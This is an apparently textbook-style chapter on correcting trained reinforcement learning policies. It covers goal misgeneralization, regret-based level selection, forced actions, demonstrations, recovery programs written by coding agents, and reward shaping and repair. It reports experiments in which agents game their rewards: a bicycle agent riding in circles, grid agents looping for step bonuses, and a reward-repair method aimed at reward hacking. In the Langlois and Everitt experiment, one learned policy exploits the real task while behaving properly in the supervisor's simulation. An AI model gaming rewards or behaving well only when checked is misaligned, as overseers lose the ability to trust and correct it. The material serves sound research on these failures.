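### When the restricted environment teaches the wrong goal

In the corridor, the key is always in cell 0. An agent trained only there can't distinguish "take the key" from "go to the left-hand wall", because both lead to the same moves and the same reward. If the key is then moved to cell 3, the agent with the patch from the earlier example goes left from cell 2 to cell 0 and finds nothing. Cell 0 is outside the patch's scope, so the base policy sends the agent back to cell 1, where the patch sends it left again. The agent keeps moving between these two cells, although the key was one step to the right of where it started.

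In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues call this kind of failure goal misgeneralization. The agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one its designers rewarded. The researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game in which the only reward is for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it, the agent still avoided obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

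In another of their experiments, agents received a reward for opening chests. Each chest used up a key, and keys were scarce during training. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agents routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, which only delayed their reward. Collecting keys, once a useful subgoal, had become a goal in its own right.

These agents trained on many different levels, but the varied layouts did not help because the coin was always in the same position. A restricted environment holds more things constant, so more coincidences of this kind are possible. The remedy is to vary whatever the specification does not mention.

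Sometimes a little variation in training is enough. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that varying the coin's position over the last 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. But when the agent had to find cheese in a maze, Langosco and colleagues had to vary the cheese's position over quite a large area before the agent stopped heading for the usual corner.

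#### Choosing levels by regret

The designer of a patch often doesn't know which coincidence to break. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, propose letting the training process search for it. Their measure is regret, the difference between the best return possible in a level $\theta$ and the return the policy actually gets there:

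$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta).$$

If an exit counts only when the agent has the key, the patched corridor agent has no regret with the key in cell 0, where it earns the maximum of 0.59. With the key in cell 3, it earns 0 out of a possible 0.9, so its regret is 0.9. An adversary that picks the levels with the highest regret would keep moving the key until the agent looked for it. To learn to look for the key, the agent must have the key's position in its state.

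Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove two results about almost optimal policies, meaning those within a small amount $\eta$ of optimal when returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A level is distinguishing if an agent can pursue the wrong goal perfectly there and still do badly on the right one. If the share of distinguishing levels in ordinary training is at most $\eta$, a policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere can still count as almost optimal, because it loses at most $\eta$ on average. If training instead minimises the regret in the worst level, an almost optimal policy has a regret of at most $\eta$ in every level, so it does well on any mix of these levels it meets later.

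In their experiments with simple mazes, ordinary training needed about 10% distinguishing levels to avoid the wrong goal in two of the three tasks and about 1% in the third. So 2%, which was enough in CoinRun, is not always enough. Methods that replay the levels with the highest estimated regret usually needed fewer distinguishing levels. In the cheese maze, for example, 1% was enough for all of these methods.

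The weak point is the regret estimate, because in practice nobody knows the best possible return. A common substitute is the best return the agent has achieved in that level. In the task with keys and chests, the agent rarely did well by chance in the distinguishing levels, so their estimated regret stayed low and the adversary seldom chose them. One method using this estimate did worse there than ordinary training. The approach also needs a reward that is correct in the unusual levels and some way of generating those levels. A method that only replays levels can't find a distinguishing level if training never produces one.

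### Practical limits

All these methods need to put the agent into a chosen state, which usually requires a simulator that can reset to it. Restoring the visible state is often not enough. *FailPoint-X* (2026), a benchmark for robots that learn from human takeovers, restores the layout and the simulator's state, then reconstructs the state of the gripper's controller from the preceding actions. Chen and Xie store the random seed and the list of actions instead of states, and replay the game up to the chosen point. In one check of 3,765 restarts, none led to a different observation. Replaying took extra simulator time, with about 45 replayed moves for every 100 new decisions in the runs that restarted by losses. Outside a simulator, something has to return the agent to the state physically, which is one use of recovery programs for robots.

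The agent may also be unable to reach an artificial start state. ε-retrain's boxes treat each feature separately, so a box around 22 sensor readings and goal coordinates can include combinations that no real room would produce. VESPA's outward rounding can have a similar effect. To check how much this matters in MountainCar, König and colleagues simulated episodes from the start regions without a proof, and 98.6% of those regions contained a real failure. They did not do this check for full-length CartPole runs. *FailPoint-X* avoids the problem by recording states that a policy reached by itself and screening out invalid starts and physics errors.

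Practice is wasted in states from which the agent cannot succeed. *X-WBC* therefore drops sections of motion in which the robot fails more than 98% of the time. This makes sense for a large motion library but could ruin a patch. The Mario bot that always runs into the same enemy has a failure rate of 100%, so the rule would exclude the situation the user wants to correct. Chen and Xie use a milder weighting, which favours saved states from which the agent sometimes wins and sometimes loses but keeps a small minimum weight for the others.

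Finally, changing the starts makes some of what the training algorithm has learned outdated. Many algorithms include a critic, which estimates the value of each state and so determines which actions count as better than expected. VESPA discards the critic and trains a new one, because the old one learned its estimates from a different distribution of states. Algorithms that store past experience and learn from it later have a similar problem. When Chen directed 18.2% of episode starts to a newly discovered weak spot, that spot made up only 2.5% of the practice at first, and the store took about 400 training rounds to catch up. A patch trained for only a few rounds on such a store would mostly practise the old situations.

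## Forcing actions and directing exploration

An agent that starts in the right place may still do the wrong thing there. In the corridor, the base policy goes right from every cell, so an agent that practises from cell 2 mostly repeats its mistake. The Mario system therefore chooses some of the bot's actions during training.

### The Mario action rule

Arzate Cruz and Igarashi choose the bot's action at each step by the rule

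$$a = \begin{cases} a_{\text{fix}} & \text{during the first few steps} \\ \text{a random action} & \text{afterwards, with probability } \psi \\ \pi(s) & \text{afterwards, with probability } 1-\psi. \end{cases}$$

Here $a_{\text{fix}}$ is the action the user suggested and $\pi$ is the base policy. The probability $\psi$ starts at 0.2 and rises by 0.05 each time the bot fails to reach the subgoal. Exploration stops after three successes, or earlier if the bot fails too often.

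One fix for the bot that runs into enemies under coins has "jump right" as the suggested action and "kill an enemy" as the subgoal. The bot has ten actions, and its base policy prefers to run in that situation. With $\psi = 0.2$ and no forced action, it would jump right at only 2% of steps, and twice in a row only 0.04% of the time.

The corridor shows how much each part of the rule contributes. Suppose the restricted training environment consists of cells 0 to 2. Reaching the key in cell 0 is a success, and stepping into cell 3 is a failure. A random move goes left half the time, so after the forced steps the agent goes left with probability $p = \psi/2$, which is 0.1 at the start. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the chances of success from cells 1 and 2. Then

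$$x_2 = p\,x_1, \qquad x_1 = p + (1-p)\,x_2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x_2 = \frac{p^2}{1-p(1-p)}.$$

With $p = 0.1$ this gives 1.1%. One forced step puts the agent in cell 1, where its chance of reaching the key is 11%, and two forced steps always take it there. The last two columns of the table give the average number of attempts until the third success, ignoring the limit on failures.

| Forced steps | Success at ψ = 0.2 | At ψ = 0.5 | At ψ = 1 | Attempts, ψ fixed at 0.2 | Attempts, ψ rising |
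|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1% | 7.7% | 33% | 273 | 20 |
| 1 | 11% | 31% | 67% | 27 | 11 |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 3 | 3 |

Raising $\psi$ helps here because the base policy keeps the agent from the key. After 16 failures, $\psi$ reaches 1 and the agent moves entirely at random. In a longer corridor, random moves would take far longer to find the key, so the forced steps would matter more.

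One forced step achieves little in this example because the base policy immediately turns the agent round. It works better when the agent makes a single wrong decision but handles what follows well, for example when a bot can already land a jump once it has started one. The calculation assumes that the forced steps come at the start of every attempt. If the system forced the bot only at the start of the first attempt, all later attempts would have the odds in the first row.

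### Learning only from what the agent tries

More training would not necessarily make up for such low odds, because an agent learns what to do in a state from what it tries there. In *Where RL Breaks*, Wang and Chen (2026) found evidence of this in language models that learn from a reward for correct answers. The state is the text written so far, and the action is how the model continues it.

A search of the models' answers found phrases that predict a wrong result. For a small model solving school mathematics problems, one such phrase was "let's recheck". The phrase marks a point from which the model rarely recovers, but it doesn't cause the failure. Over 210 steps of reinforcement learning, the model's accuracy during training rose from 0.2% to 47%. The share of answers that reached one of these points stayed between 5% and 7%, and the success rate from there rose only in line with overall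 accuracy. Late in training, the model answered 46% of the affected questions correctly in at least one other attempt. The model could therefore often solve these questions, but it had few successful continuations to learn from at the points where it got stuck.

Wang and Chen supplied the missing experience before reinforcement learning began. They searched the models' original training text for passages containing the phrases, trained the model on 35 million tokens (word fragments) of these passages, and then repeated the same reinforcement learning. A control model received the same amount of text, retrieved with neutral phrases. The targeted text gave higher accuracy than the control text in 10 of 11 comparisons. In the one comparison they repeated with three random seeds, which inserted the text early, accuracy was 38.2% with the targeted text, 36.2% with the control text and 37.4% with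 no extra text.

These gains are small, given that results varied by about one percentage point between seeds and most comparisons used a single seed. The control also raised the success rate from the marked points by a similar amount, so the gain in accuracy may not come from repairing those points. The clearest improvements were in specific operations, which a passage can demonstrate. Before the extra training, a stronger model never succeeded when its answer contained "the inverse of A", but afterwards it succeeded about half the time. Answers with phrases such as "let's recheck" improved by only one or two points, perhaps because a passage can't show what went wrong in the model's own calculation.

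Forcing an action supplies a missing continuation more directly, because the agent carries it out in the state where it is needed. The agent then has to learn from an action it didn't choose.

### Learning from actions the agent did not choose

Standard reinforcement learning assumes that the environment executes whatever action the policy selects. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) drops this assumption. Its modified-action Markov decision process adds a function $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$, the probability that the agent executes action $a$ in state $s$ when its policy is $\pi$. If nothing interferes, this equals the policy's probability of choosing $a$. During a forced step to the left, it is 1 for "left" regardless of the policy. The function may depend on the whole policy, so it can also describe a supervisor who examines an agent before letting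 it act.

The effect of a modification depends on the learning algorithm. Three of the algorithms they studied update Q values. After action $a$ in state $s$ gives reward $r$ and leads to state $s'$, they move $Q(s,a)$ towards

$$r + \gamma\, Q(s', a'),$$

but they use different actions for $a'$. Evolution strategies, the fourth method, use no Q values. They try out whole policies and favour those that collect the most reward.

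| Algorithm | Next action $a'$ in the update | Response to modified actions |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The action with the highest Q value | Ignores them |
| Virtual Sarsa | An action drawn from the agent's own policy | Ignores them |
| Empirical Sarsa | The action the agent actually executes next | Adapts to later ones, ignores the current one |
| Evolution strategies | None | Adapts to all of them, including by avoiding them |

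Langlois and Everitt tested these predictions with an agent that chooses between a simulated task and a real one. Completing the task properly earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. When the agent chooses the real task, a supervisor first simulates its policy. If the policy exploits the simulated task, the supervisor aborts the real one and the agent loses 3.

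In all 100 training runs, Q-learning and virtual Sarsa produced agents that chose the real task, tried to exploit it and were stopped. Empirical Sarsa produced agents that chose the simulated task, where nobody would stop them, and exploited that. Evolution strategies found a policy that completes the simulated task properly and exploits the real one, so the supervisor doesn't stop it. Langlois and Everitt consider the first kind of agent arguably preferable, although it receives the least reward, because it makes the flaw in the reward obvious.

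For a patch, the learner should ignore the forcing, because the patched agent will later have to take the action by itself. In the corridor with two forced steps, every policy reaches the key in every attempt. Evolution strategies would give the same score to a policy that goes left and one that goes right, so they would get no signal to change the base policy, and the agent would go right again once the forcing stopped. Q-learning would learn that going left from cell 2 leads towards the key, and the agent would keep going left, provided that going right had a lower estimated value.

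That condition can fail because the agent has never tried going right during this training. Suppose reaching the key gives a reward of 1 and the learner starts from the base policy's Q values. Going left is worth 1 from cell 1 and 0.9 from cell 2. Going right from cell 2 keeps its old value, also 0.9, so the learner has no reason to prefer going left. The proof that Q-learning finds the best policy assumes that it keeps trying every action in every state. Langlois and Everitt point out that occasional random moves don't guarantee this when something else can override them.

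If the forcing will stop after training, the learner must also record the action the system executed rather than the one the policy chose. If the policy chooses "right", the system executes "left", and the log records "right", the learner will conclude that going right from cell 2 leads to the key, and the patch will fail once the forcing stops. Recording the chosen action is useful when the modification is permanent, because the learner then treats the modification as a property of the environment. In another of Langlois and Everitt's tests, drinking whisky makes an agent's later moves partly random, and Q-learning agents drank it because they ignored this effect. Langlois and Everitt note that recording the chosen action would teach the agents to avoid the whisky.

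### Why a model-based patch is less exposed

The Mario system avoids most of these problems by learning a model first and a policy afterwards. While the bot explores, the system counts how often each executed action leads from one state to another. It then estimates transition probabilities from these counts and computes the best policy for them, as if the agent were free to choose every action. The forced steps affect which transitions the system observes and how often, but not what follows a given action in a given state.

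The base policy also stays fixed during exploration, so nothing in the training can learn to rely on the forcing or to get around it. The new policy uses the suggested action only if, under the model, it leads to the subgoal sooner or more reliably than the alternatives.

The model can still be wrong in two ways. First, it has no information about actions the bot never tried, and with only three successes it may rest on very few observations. An action that works half the time will work three times in a row in one case out of eight. Second, the state description can leave out relevant information. The Mario bot's features don't include its speed, so the model treats a jump after a forced run the same as a jump from a standstill. If all the bot's successes came after a run, the estimated probabilities may be too high when it arrives slowly.

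Forcing a few steps thus suits a learner that plans from a model. Other learners often need more help, either because they don't plan or because the correction takes more than one suggested action.

### Advice, interventions and demonstrations

Arzate Cruz and Igarashi compare their rule with two milder forms of guidance. In goal biasing, the user points to an object on the screen and the agent favours actions that move it closer to that object. This requires a model precise enough to identify those actions, whereas a suggested action works without one. In action biasing, the user rates actions as good or bad and the agent favours the good ones. The user can rate an action only after the agent has taken it, so at $\psi = 0.2$ they would wait about ten attempts for the corridor agent to go left from cell 2. With a suggestion, the user can introduce an action that the agent would hardly ever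 try.

Stronger guidance replaces the user's single action with a longer sequence of correct ones. In the 2020 method by Zhou and colleagues, the sequence comes from the safety controller's interventions. In the simplest version of the repair, the policy learns to imitate the runs that the controller kept safe.

This version also copies the controller's poor driving. In a simulated roundabout with an icy patch, the original policy averaged its target speed of 8 metres per second but slid out of the lane. The controller brought the car back but at one point slowed it to 1.2 metres per second, and the policy that imitated these runs slowed to 2.4. Zhou and colleagues' second version therefore adjusts the safe runs towards what the original policy would have done, as far as the safety limits allow, before training on them. The resulting policy never fell below 5.2 metres per second and stayed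 closer to the middle of the lane, at 0.63 metres on average compared with 1.1.

The difference was clearest once the ice was gone. The policy from the simple repair still steered inwards where the ice had been and briefly crossed the inner edge of the lane, a regression. The car's state included its position, speed and heading but nothing about ice, so the policy had learned to react to the location. The policy from the second version stayed in its lane.

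The repaired policy also no longer had to wait for the controller, which averaged 0.39 seconds per decision when the car needed a decision every 0.03 seconds. The neural network took 0.0003 seconds.

In *Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data*, Tappler, Pferscher and colleagues (2024) generate demonstrations by searching. They also use *Super Mario Bros.*, but with a neural network that takes the screen image as input. A search first finds one way through the level, backing up whenever Mario dies. The points it returns to serve as test cases because they are close to danger but still allow escape. A genetic algorithm then varies the successful run over 5,000 episodes to produce many different runs.

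The repair method collects the parts of these runs near the failed test cases. The network trains on its own experience mixed with these demonstrations, whose share rises gradually from zero to one half. An additional training term raises the value of each demonstrated action above those of the alternatives. This addresses the problem in the corridor example, where an untried action kept its old value.

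On the third level, continuing ordinary training for 15,000 episodes improved neither score nor safety. A first repair brought the test failures close to zero, but the score stayed low because Mario now died at a point that the tests didn't cover. Adding demonstrations from around there and training longer raised the score and kept the failures low. On the fourth level, the first repair fixed most of the failed test cases but made the policy less safe overall, because it caused new failures elsewhere. Tappler and colleagues report that one or two rounds of repair were enough in most cases. Both approaches used a similar number of episodes, but the comparison covers only one base policy per level, repaired in five runs.

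### Recovery programs written by coding agents

By November 2026, researchers were using coding agents to produce such demonstrations for robots. The policies they repair are vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. These policies learn mainly by imitation, so the corrections take the form of examples to copy.

In *Agentic-Teacher* (Teng, Xie and colleagues, 2026), the coding agent compares failed runs with successful ones and estimates the frame where the mistake began. A simulator replays the run up to that frame, and the agent writes a program that observes the scene, controls the robot and finishes the task. It tests the program on one failure, then on two more starting points, then on the rest of the group, and revises it whenever a test fails. Shen and colleagues found that AI models often misjudge where a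 run first went wrong, but a bad choice does less harm here. No program will succeed from a frame that is too late, while a frame that is too early only leaves the program more of the task to do.

Teng and colleagues tested the retrained policies in simulation without the agent's help, running each task 50 times. For comparison, they retrained the same policies on only the policies' own successful runs.

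| Benchmark | Before | Trained on own successes | Agentic-Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10 | 79.4% | 81.4% | 87.8% |
| MetaWorld-10 | 80.4% | 85.2% | 90.6% |
| Three RoboCasa tasks | 0% | Not possible | 30.0% |

On the RoboCasa tasks, as in the corridor's first row, the policy never succeeded, so it had no successes to learn from. On two of these tasks, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm found no successful runs in 400 attempts per task, while the coding agent produced 139 on average.

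The repairs also reduced specific failures. When the robot had to put two coffee pots on a stove, it misaligned the handle in 22% of runs before the repair and in none afterwards. The failure rate for reaching the second pot fell only from 10% to 8%. Many of the other listed failures occurred in just one run out of 50 (2%), so their disappearance is weak evidence that the repairs worked.

A successful correction can still be useless as a training example. When Teng and colleagues trained a policy on the programs' unmodified successful runs, it succeeded in 0% of tests. They suggest that the programs move so smoothly and repetitively that the runs cover only a narrow range of situations, so a small error takes the policy into an unfamiliar one. Adding small disturbances to the programs' movements raised success to 81%, because the runs then included recoveries from slightly wrong positions.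 Removing frames in which nothing happened raised it to 89%. Discarding runs that the original policy predicted very poorly raised it to 95%, although this left fewer runs to train on.

Qi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RoboCoEvo*, found another way that good corrections can do harm. Their coding agent groups recurring failures and, for each group, writes one program to detect the failure in recorded runs and another to recover from it. A recovery program must succeed in at least 70% of cases that the agent did not use to develop it. The system then creates variations of each failure by moving the robot and objects slightly, and records the recoveries. The policy trains on equal shares of these recoveries and its original demonstrations, for the same reason that start-state mixtures include ordinary starts.

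Qi and colleagues tested whether the grouping matters by letting separate agents correct each failure with its own program. They used a household task in which the robot picks up rubbish, and measured the share of the task's goals that it achieved.

| Training data added | Share of goals achieved |
|---|---|
| None | 0.633 |
| Successful runs, not aimed at failures | 0.642 |
| A separate correction for each failure | 0.267 |
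| A separate correction for each failure, with varied starting points | 0.483 |
| One program per group of failures | 0.758 |
| One program per group, with varied starting points | 0.84 |

The separate corrections made the policy much worse, although each had worked. The robot can reach the same position with its arm, trunk and base in many different arrangements, so the agents solved similar situations in different ways. Qi and colleagues conclude that the policy could not learn a consistent response from their solutions. The table covers one task and 40 test runs per policy, but the drop from 0.633 to 0.267 is large.

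Agentic-Teacher improved its examples by making them more varied, whereas RoboCoEvo improved them by making them more alike. These findings are compatible if the situations should vary but the response to each should stay the same. Agentic-Teacher's disturbances change where the robot ends up while the same program keeps steering it, and RoboCoEvo applies one program to many versions of a failure.

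RoboCoEvo then repeats all this after each retraining. Over two rounds, average success rose from 79% to 93% on RoboTwin, a set of 50 two-armed tasks, from 79% to 91% on ten RoboCasa tasks, and from 23% to 34% on six long household tasks. The diagnosis had to be repeated because the policy's failures changed. The old detectors recognised at least 94% of failures before retraining but only 54% to 72% afterwards. Once the agent had revised them, they recognised at least 93%. But on a task that involves setting mousetraps, success rose from 20% to 25% in the first round and fell to 18% in the second.

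### When the suggested action is wrong

All these methods assume good guidance. The effect of a bad suggestion depends on whether the agent can recover from it and on how the agent learns.

A patch cannot work if its suggested action makes failure certain. If the corridor's designer mistakenly suggests "right", the agent steps into cell 3 and fails on the first move of every attempt. Raising $\psi$ doesn't help, because the random moves begin only after the forced steps, and by then the attempt is over. A correct suggestion that comes one move too late fails in the same way. In both cases, exploration stops at the failure limit, but the algorithm published by Arzate Cruz and Igarashi still computes a replacement policy. If the only reward is for reaching the subgoal and no attempt has reached it, every action has the same estimated value, so the new policy is arbitrary. An implementation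 should discard such a patch.

A suggestion that only causes a detour does little harm in a model-based system. Suppose the key is in cell 3, the restricted training environment includes that cell, and the designer still suggests "left". The agent moves from cell 2 to cell 1, then the base policy takes it right twice and it finds the key. The model now contains the step from cell 2 to cell 3, and going right from cell 2 is worth 1, compared with 0.81 for going left first. The computed policy therefore goes right, despite the suggestion. An agent that learned by imitating the same run would have one example of each action from cell 2, a small version of the inconsistency that damaged the robot policy.

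A bad suggestion can also succeed in training but cause failure later. Suppose the corridor agent must leave within five moves. Going left twice still gets it the key, so the training counts as a success, but the exit is then four moves away and only three remain. The two robot systems handle this risk differently. Teng and colleagues accept a correction only if the program finishes the whole remaining task. Qi and colleagues require the program to complete only the step where the robot failed, which makes recovery programs easier to write but leaves the rest of the task to the policy.

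## Rewarding only the subgoal, or repairing the reward

Forced actions and demonstrations determine what the agent experiences, but what it learns from that experience depends on the reward. The Mario system swaps the reward for a simpler one while it computes a patch. The alternative is to correct the reward and retrain the policy on it.

### The goal-only reward

While the bot practises in its small level, Arzate Cruz and Igarashi switch off every reward except the one for the chosen subgoal. If the user picks "kill an enemy", the bot earns nothing for moving right and loses nothing by reaching a state that normally carries a penalty. In the corridor, the goal-only reward is

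$$r_{\text{fix}}(s,a,s') = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the agent takes the key on this move} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Arzate Cruz and Igarashi call this reward shaping. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) uses that term only for rewards added to the task's own reward, and puts rewards that replace it in a separate class. The main guarantee about shaping, described below, does not cover replacement rewards.

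A short training run is enough for a goal-only reward because the agent has little to learn. In the whole corridor, it has seven decisions to make, one in each of cells 1 to 3 without the key and one in each of cells 0 to 3 with it. If it practises only in cells 0 to 2 and stops at the key, it has only two. The reward also arrives after two moves, whereas reaching the exit by way of the key takes six. Going left from cell 2 has a value of 0.9 and going right has a value of 0, so even rough estimates lead to the correct choice.

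Because it is so simple, the goal-only reward does not reflect the drop in the original return from 0.9 to 0.59 caused by the detour. If the key were 20 cells to the left of the start, fetching it would reduce the original return to about 0.013, and goal-only training would still send the agent left. The designer has to decide beforehand that the subgoal is worth the lost return.

Goal-only training also ignores what happens after the subgoal. If Mario dies before he kills the enemy, the attempt earns no reward, so training still discourages dying early. But if he kills the enemy with a jump that carries him into a pit, the attempt counts as one of the three successes. A stricter subgoal, such as "kill the enemy and be alive two seconds later", would exclude such attempts, but only if Mario dies within those two seconds.

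### Adding a bonus to the original reward

The designer could instead keep the original reward and add a bonus $b$ for taking the key. The agent would then weigh the key against the delay. From cell 2, the bonus arrives on the second move and the exit reward on the sixth, so fetching the key is better if

$$0.9\,b + 0.9^5 > 0.9, \quad\text{that is, if } b > 0.344.$$

Any smaller bonus leaves the best policy from the start position unchanged. The threshold depends on where the agent is:

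| Agent without the key in | Return for leaving at once | Return for fetching the key first | Bonus needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 | 0.81 | $b$ + 0.656 | 0.154 |
| Cell 2 | 0.9 | 0.9$b$ + 0.590 | 0.344 |
| Cell 3 | 1 | 0.81$b$ + 0.531 | 0.578 |

With a bonus of 0.4, for example, the agent fetches the key from cell 2 but not from cell 3. The designer specifies the scope of a policy patch directly, but controls where a bonus changes behaviour only through its size. The right size is easy to work out in a corridor, but in a game with many competing rewards the designer would have to find it by trial and error, retraining the agent each time.

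The calculation assumes that the agent gets the bonus only once. Suppose the designer pays it on every entry to cell 0. An agent that has just taken the key can leave, which is worth $0.9^3 = 0.729$, or step out to cell 1 and back for ever, which is worth

$$0.9\,b + 0.9^3 b + 0.9^5 b + \cdots = \frac{0.9\,b}{1-0.81} \approx 4.74\,b.$$

Shuttling is better once $b$ exceeds about 0.154. But the agent won't fetch the key and then leave unless $b$ is above 0.344, so no size of repeated bonus produces the behaviour the designer wants. If $b$ is below 0.19, the agent in cell 2 leaves without the key, and if $b$ is above 0.19, it never leaves.

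Real agents have the same problem. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm taught an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, had a language model write rewards for small grid worlds, including one in which the agent must find a key, open a door and reach a goal. One of the rewards gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward, and it learned to walk in circles and completed the task only about 5% of the time.

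### Potential-based shaping

There is a way of adding rewards that rules out such loops. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, use a potential function $\Phi$, which assigns a number to each state, and add to every move the reward

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

They proved that the new reward then has exactly the same optimal policies as the old one. They also proved that no other form of shaping reward guarantees this, because for any other form there are environments in which adding it makes a worse policy optimal.

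The proof rests on a cancellation. Over a run of $T$ moves, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

$$\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\gamma^k\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{k+1}) - \Phi(s_k)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0),$$

because each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the potential is zero where the episode ends, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. Every policy that starts in $s_0$ therefore gains or loses the same amount, and the order of the policies doesn't change. According to Klassen, the same holds for policies that are merely close to the best.

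In the corridor, the designer might set the potential to 1 whenever the agent holds the key and 0 otherwise. Taking the key then adds 0.9 to the reward, each of the next three moves subtracts 0.1, and the move to the exit subtracts 1 because the potential drops back to 0. After discounting, these changes sum to $0.81 - 0.22 - 0.59 = 0$, so the return for fetching the key is still 0.59 and the agent is still better off going straight to the exit.

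This depends on the potential being zero at the end of the episode. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives this condition from the fact that a finished episode has no further value. If the designer forgets it and leaves the potential at 1 when the agent exits with the key, the shaping rewards add up to $0.9^6 \approx 0.53$ instead of 0. Fetching the key is then worth 1.12, more than leaving immediately. This mistake changes the best policy, in this case to the one the designer wanted.

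Potential-based shaping therefore can't repair a reward that omits the key. It helps when the reward is right but comes too late for the agent to learn quickly. Suppose the exit gives a reward only if the agent has the key, so fetching the key is already the best policy. Without shaping, an agent gets no reward until it has made six correct moves. Klassen points out that learning becomes easy if the potential of each state equals the best return possible from there. In this version of the corridor, going left from cell 2 would then earn 0 and going right would earn about −0.11, so the agent would learn from a wrong move immediately.

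Nobody knows the best possible return before training, so the designer has to estimate it. Ng and colleagues tested a grid world in which the agent must collect four numbered flags in order before it goes to the goal. One of their potentials was

$$\Phi(s) = -\frac{5 - n - 0.5}{5}\,t,$$

where $n$ is the number of flags collected and $t$ is a rough estimate of the steps the whole task takes. Each flag raises the potential by a fifth of $t$. A sequence of subgoals thus becomes a series of early rewards without changing what counts as success.

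Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* showed that a Q-learning agent that receives the shaping rewards makes the same updates as an agent without them whose Q values start at $\Phi(s)$. The two also behave identically if they choose actions by comparing Q values, with or without occasional random moves. The potential is therefore a first guess about how good each state is, which the agent gradually corrects.

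A patch may stop training before that correction is complete. The theorem concerns the best policy, not the policy the agent has learned after a few attempts, and *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) warns that a bad potential can slow learning arbitrarily. A good potential could therefore greatly help a method that updates Q values, while a bad one could leave it with the wrong policy at the end of a short run. Either would have little effect on the Mario system, because its exploration does not depend on the new reward and the potential cancels out when the system computes a policy from the learned model.

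### Revising a reward automatically

Shaping of this kind can't fix a reward that is itself wrong. Wang and colleagues automated the usual cycle of writing a reward, watching the agent and revising. After each test run of 500 episodes, their system checks for warning signs. For example, if the agent collects a high reward but completes the task less than 20% of the time, it is probably earning the extra rewards without finishing. A language model then uses the warning to rewrite the reward, up to three times.

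| Success rate | Original reward | First written reward | Revised reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key and door, 8×8 grid | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% |
| Key in a corridor of rooms | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% |
| Crossing a gap in lava | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% |

Revision helped most in the two tasks with a key, where the subgoals are explicit. In the lava task, every reward the language model wrote was worse than the original.

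Much of the gain in the first two tasks came not from diagnosis but from a general list of common mistakes in reward design, which the revision prompts also contained. Agents reached 87.6% and 70.7% with this list but no specific warnings, compared with 68.6% and 11.5% with neither. Wang and colleagues then compared first attempts and revisions that used the same list, with three language models on both tasks, and none of the six differences was statistically reliable. Their check for unearned rewards also raised false alarms. When they removed it, success in the corridor of rooms rose from 71% to 100%, although this test had only three runs. They suspect that the false alarms had made the model rewrite rewards that already worked.

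### Preference-Based Reward Repair

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the original reward and learn a correction $g$ to add to it:

$$\hat r(s,a,s') = \hat r_{\text{proxy}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s').$$

The original reward, $\hat r_{\text{proxy}}$, is only a proxy for what people want, so the method corrects it using human comparisons between runs. In each round, the method trains a policy on the current reward, pairs that policy's runs with runs from a reference policy, and asks a person which run in each pair they prefer. The reference policy can be an old controller or a rough imitation of human behaviour. The comparisons therefore focus on mistakes that the current reward encourages.

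In the corridor, the trained policy leaves at once and the reference policy fetches the key. The proxy ranks the first run higher, 0.9 against 0.59, and the designer prefers the second. The correction could reverse this ranking by raising the reward of the run with the key or by lowering the reward of the run without it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues favour lowering, because most known cases of reward hacking, where an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers did not want, involve a reward that is too high somewhere. They train the correction to minimise

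$$L_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1 \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{ranked correctly}}\big[g(\tau_1)^2 + g(\tau_2)^2\big] + \lambda_2 \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{ranked wrongly}}\big[g(\tau_{\text{preferred}})^2\big].$$

Here $\tau$ is a run and $g(\tau)$ is the discounted sum of the corrections along it. $L_{\text{pref}}$ is the standard loss for learning from preferences, which is small when the corrected reward agrees with the person's preferences. The $\lambda_1$ term keeps the correction near zero on pairs that the proxy already ranked as the person did. The $\lambda_2$ term keeps it near zero on the preferred run of each wrongly ranked pair, so that the correction changes the other run instead. Both weights shrink as the number of pairs the proxy ranked correctly grows, so the method can eventually raise a reward that was too low.

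From cell 2, lowering the reward for leaving without the key by more than 0.344 is enough, the same amount as for the one-time bonus. The reduction has the advantage over the bonus that the agent can't collect it repeatedly. But the method compares whole runs, so it doesn't show which move was at fault. It could just as well lower the reward for moving from cell 2 to cell 3, and an agent that started in cell 3 would then still leave without the key.

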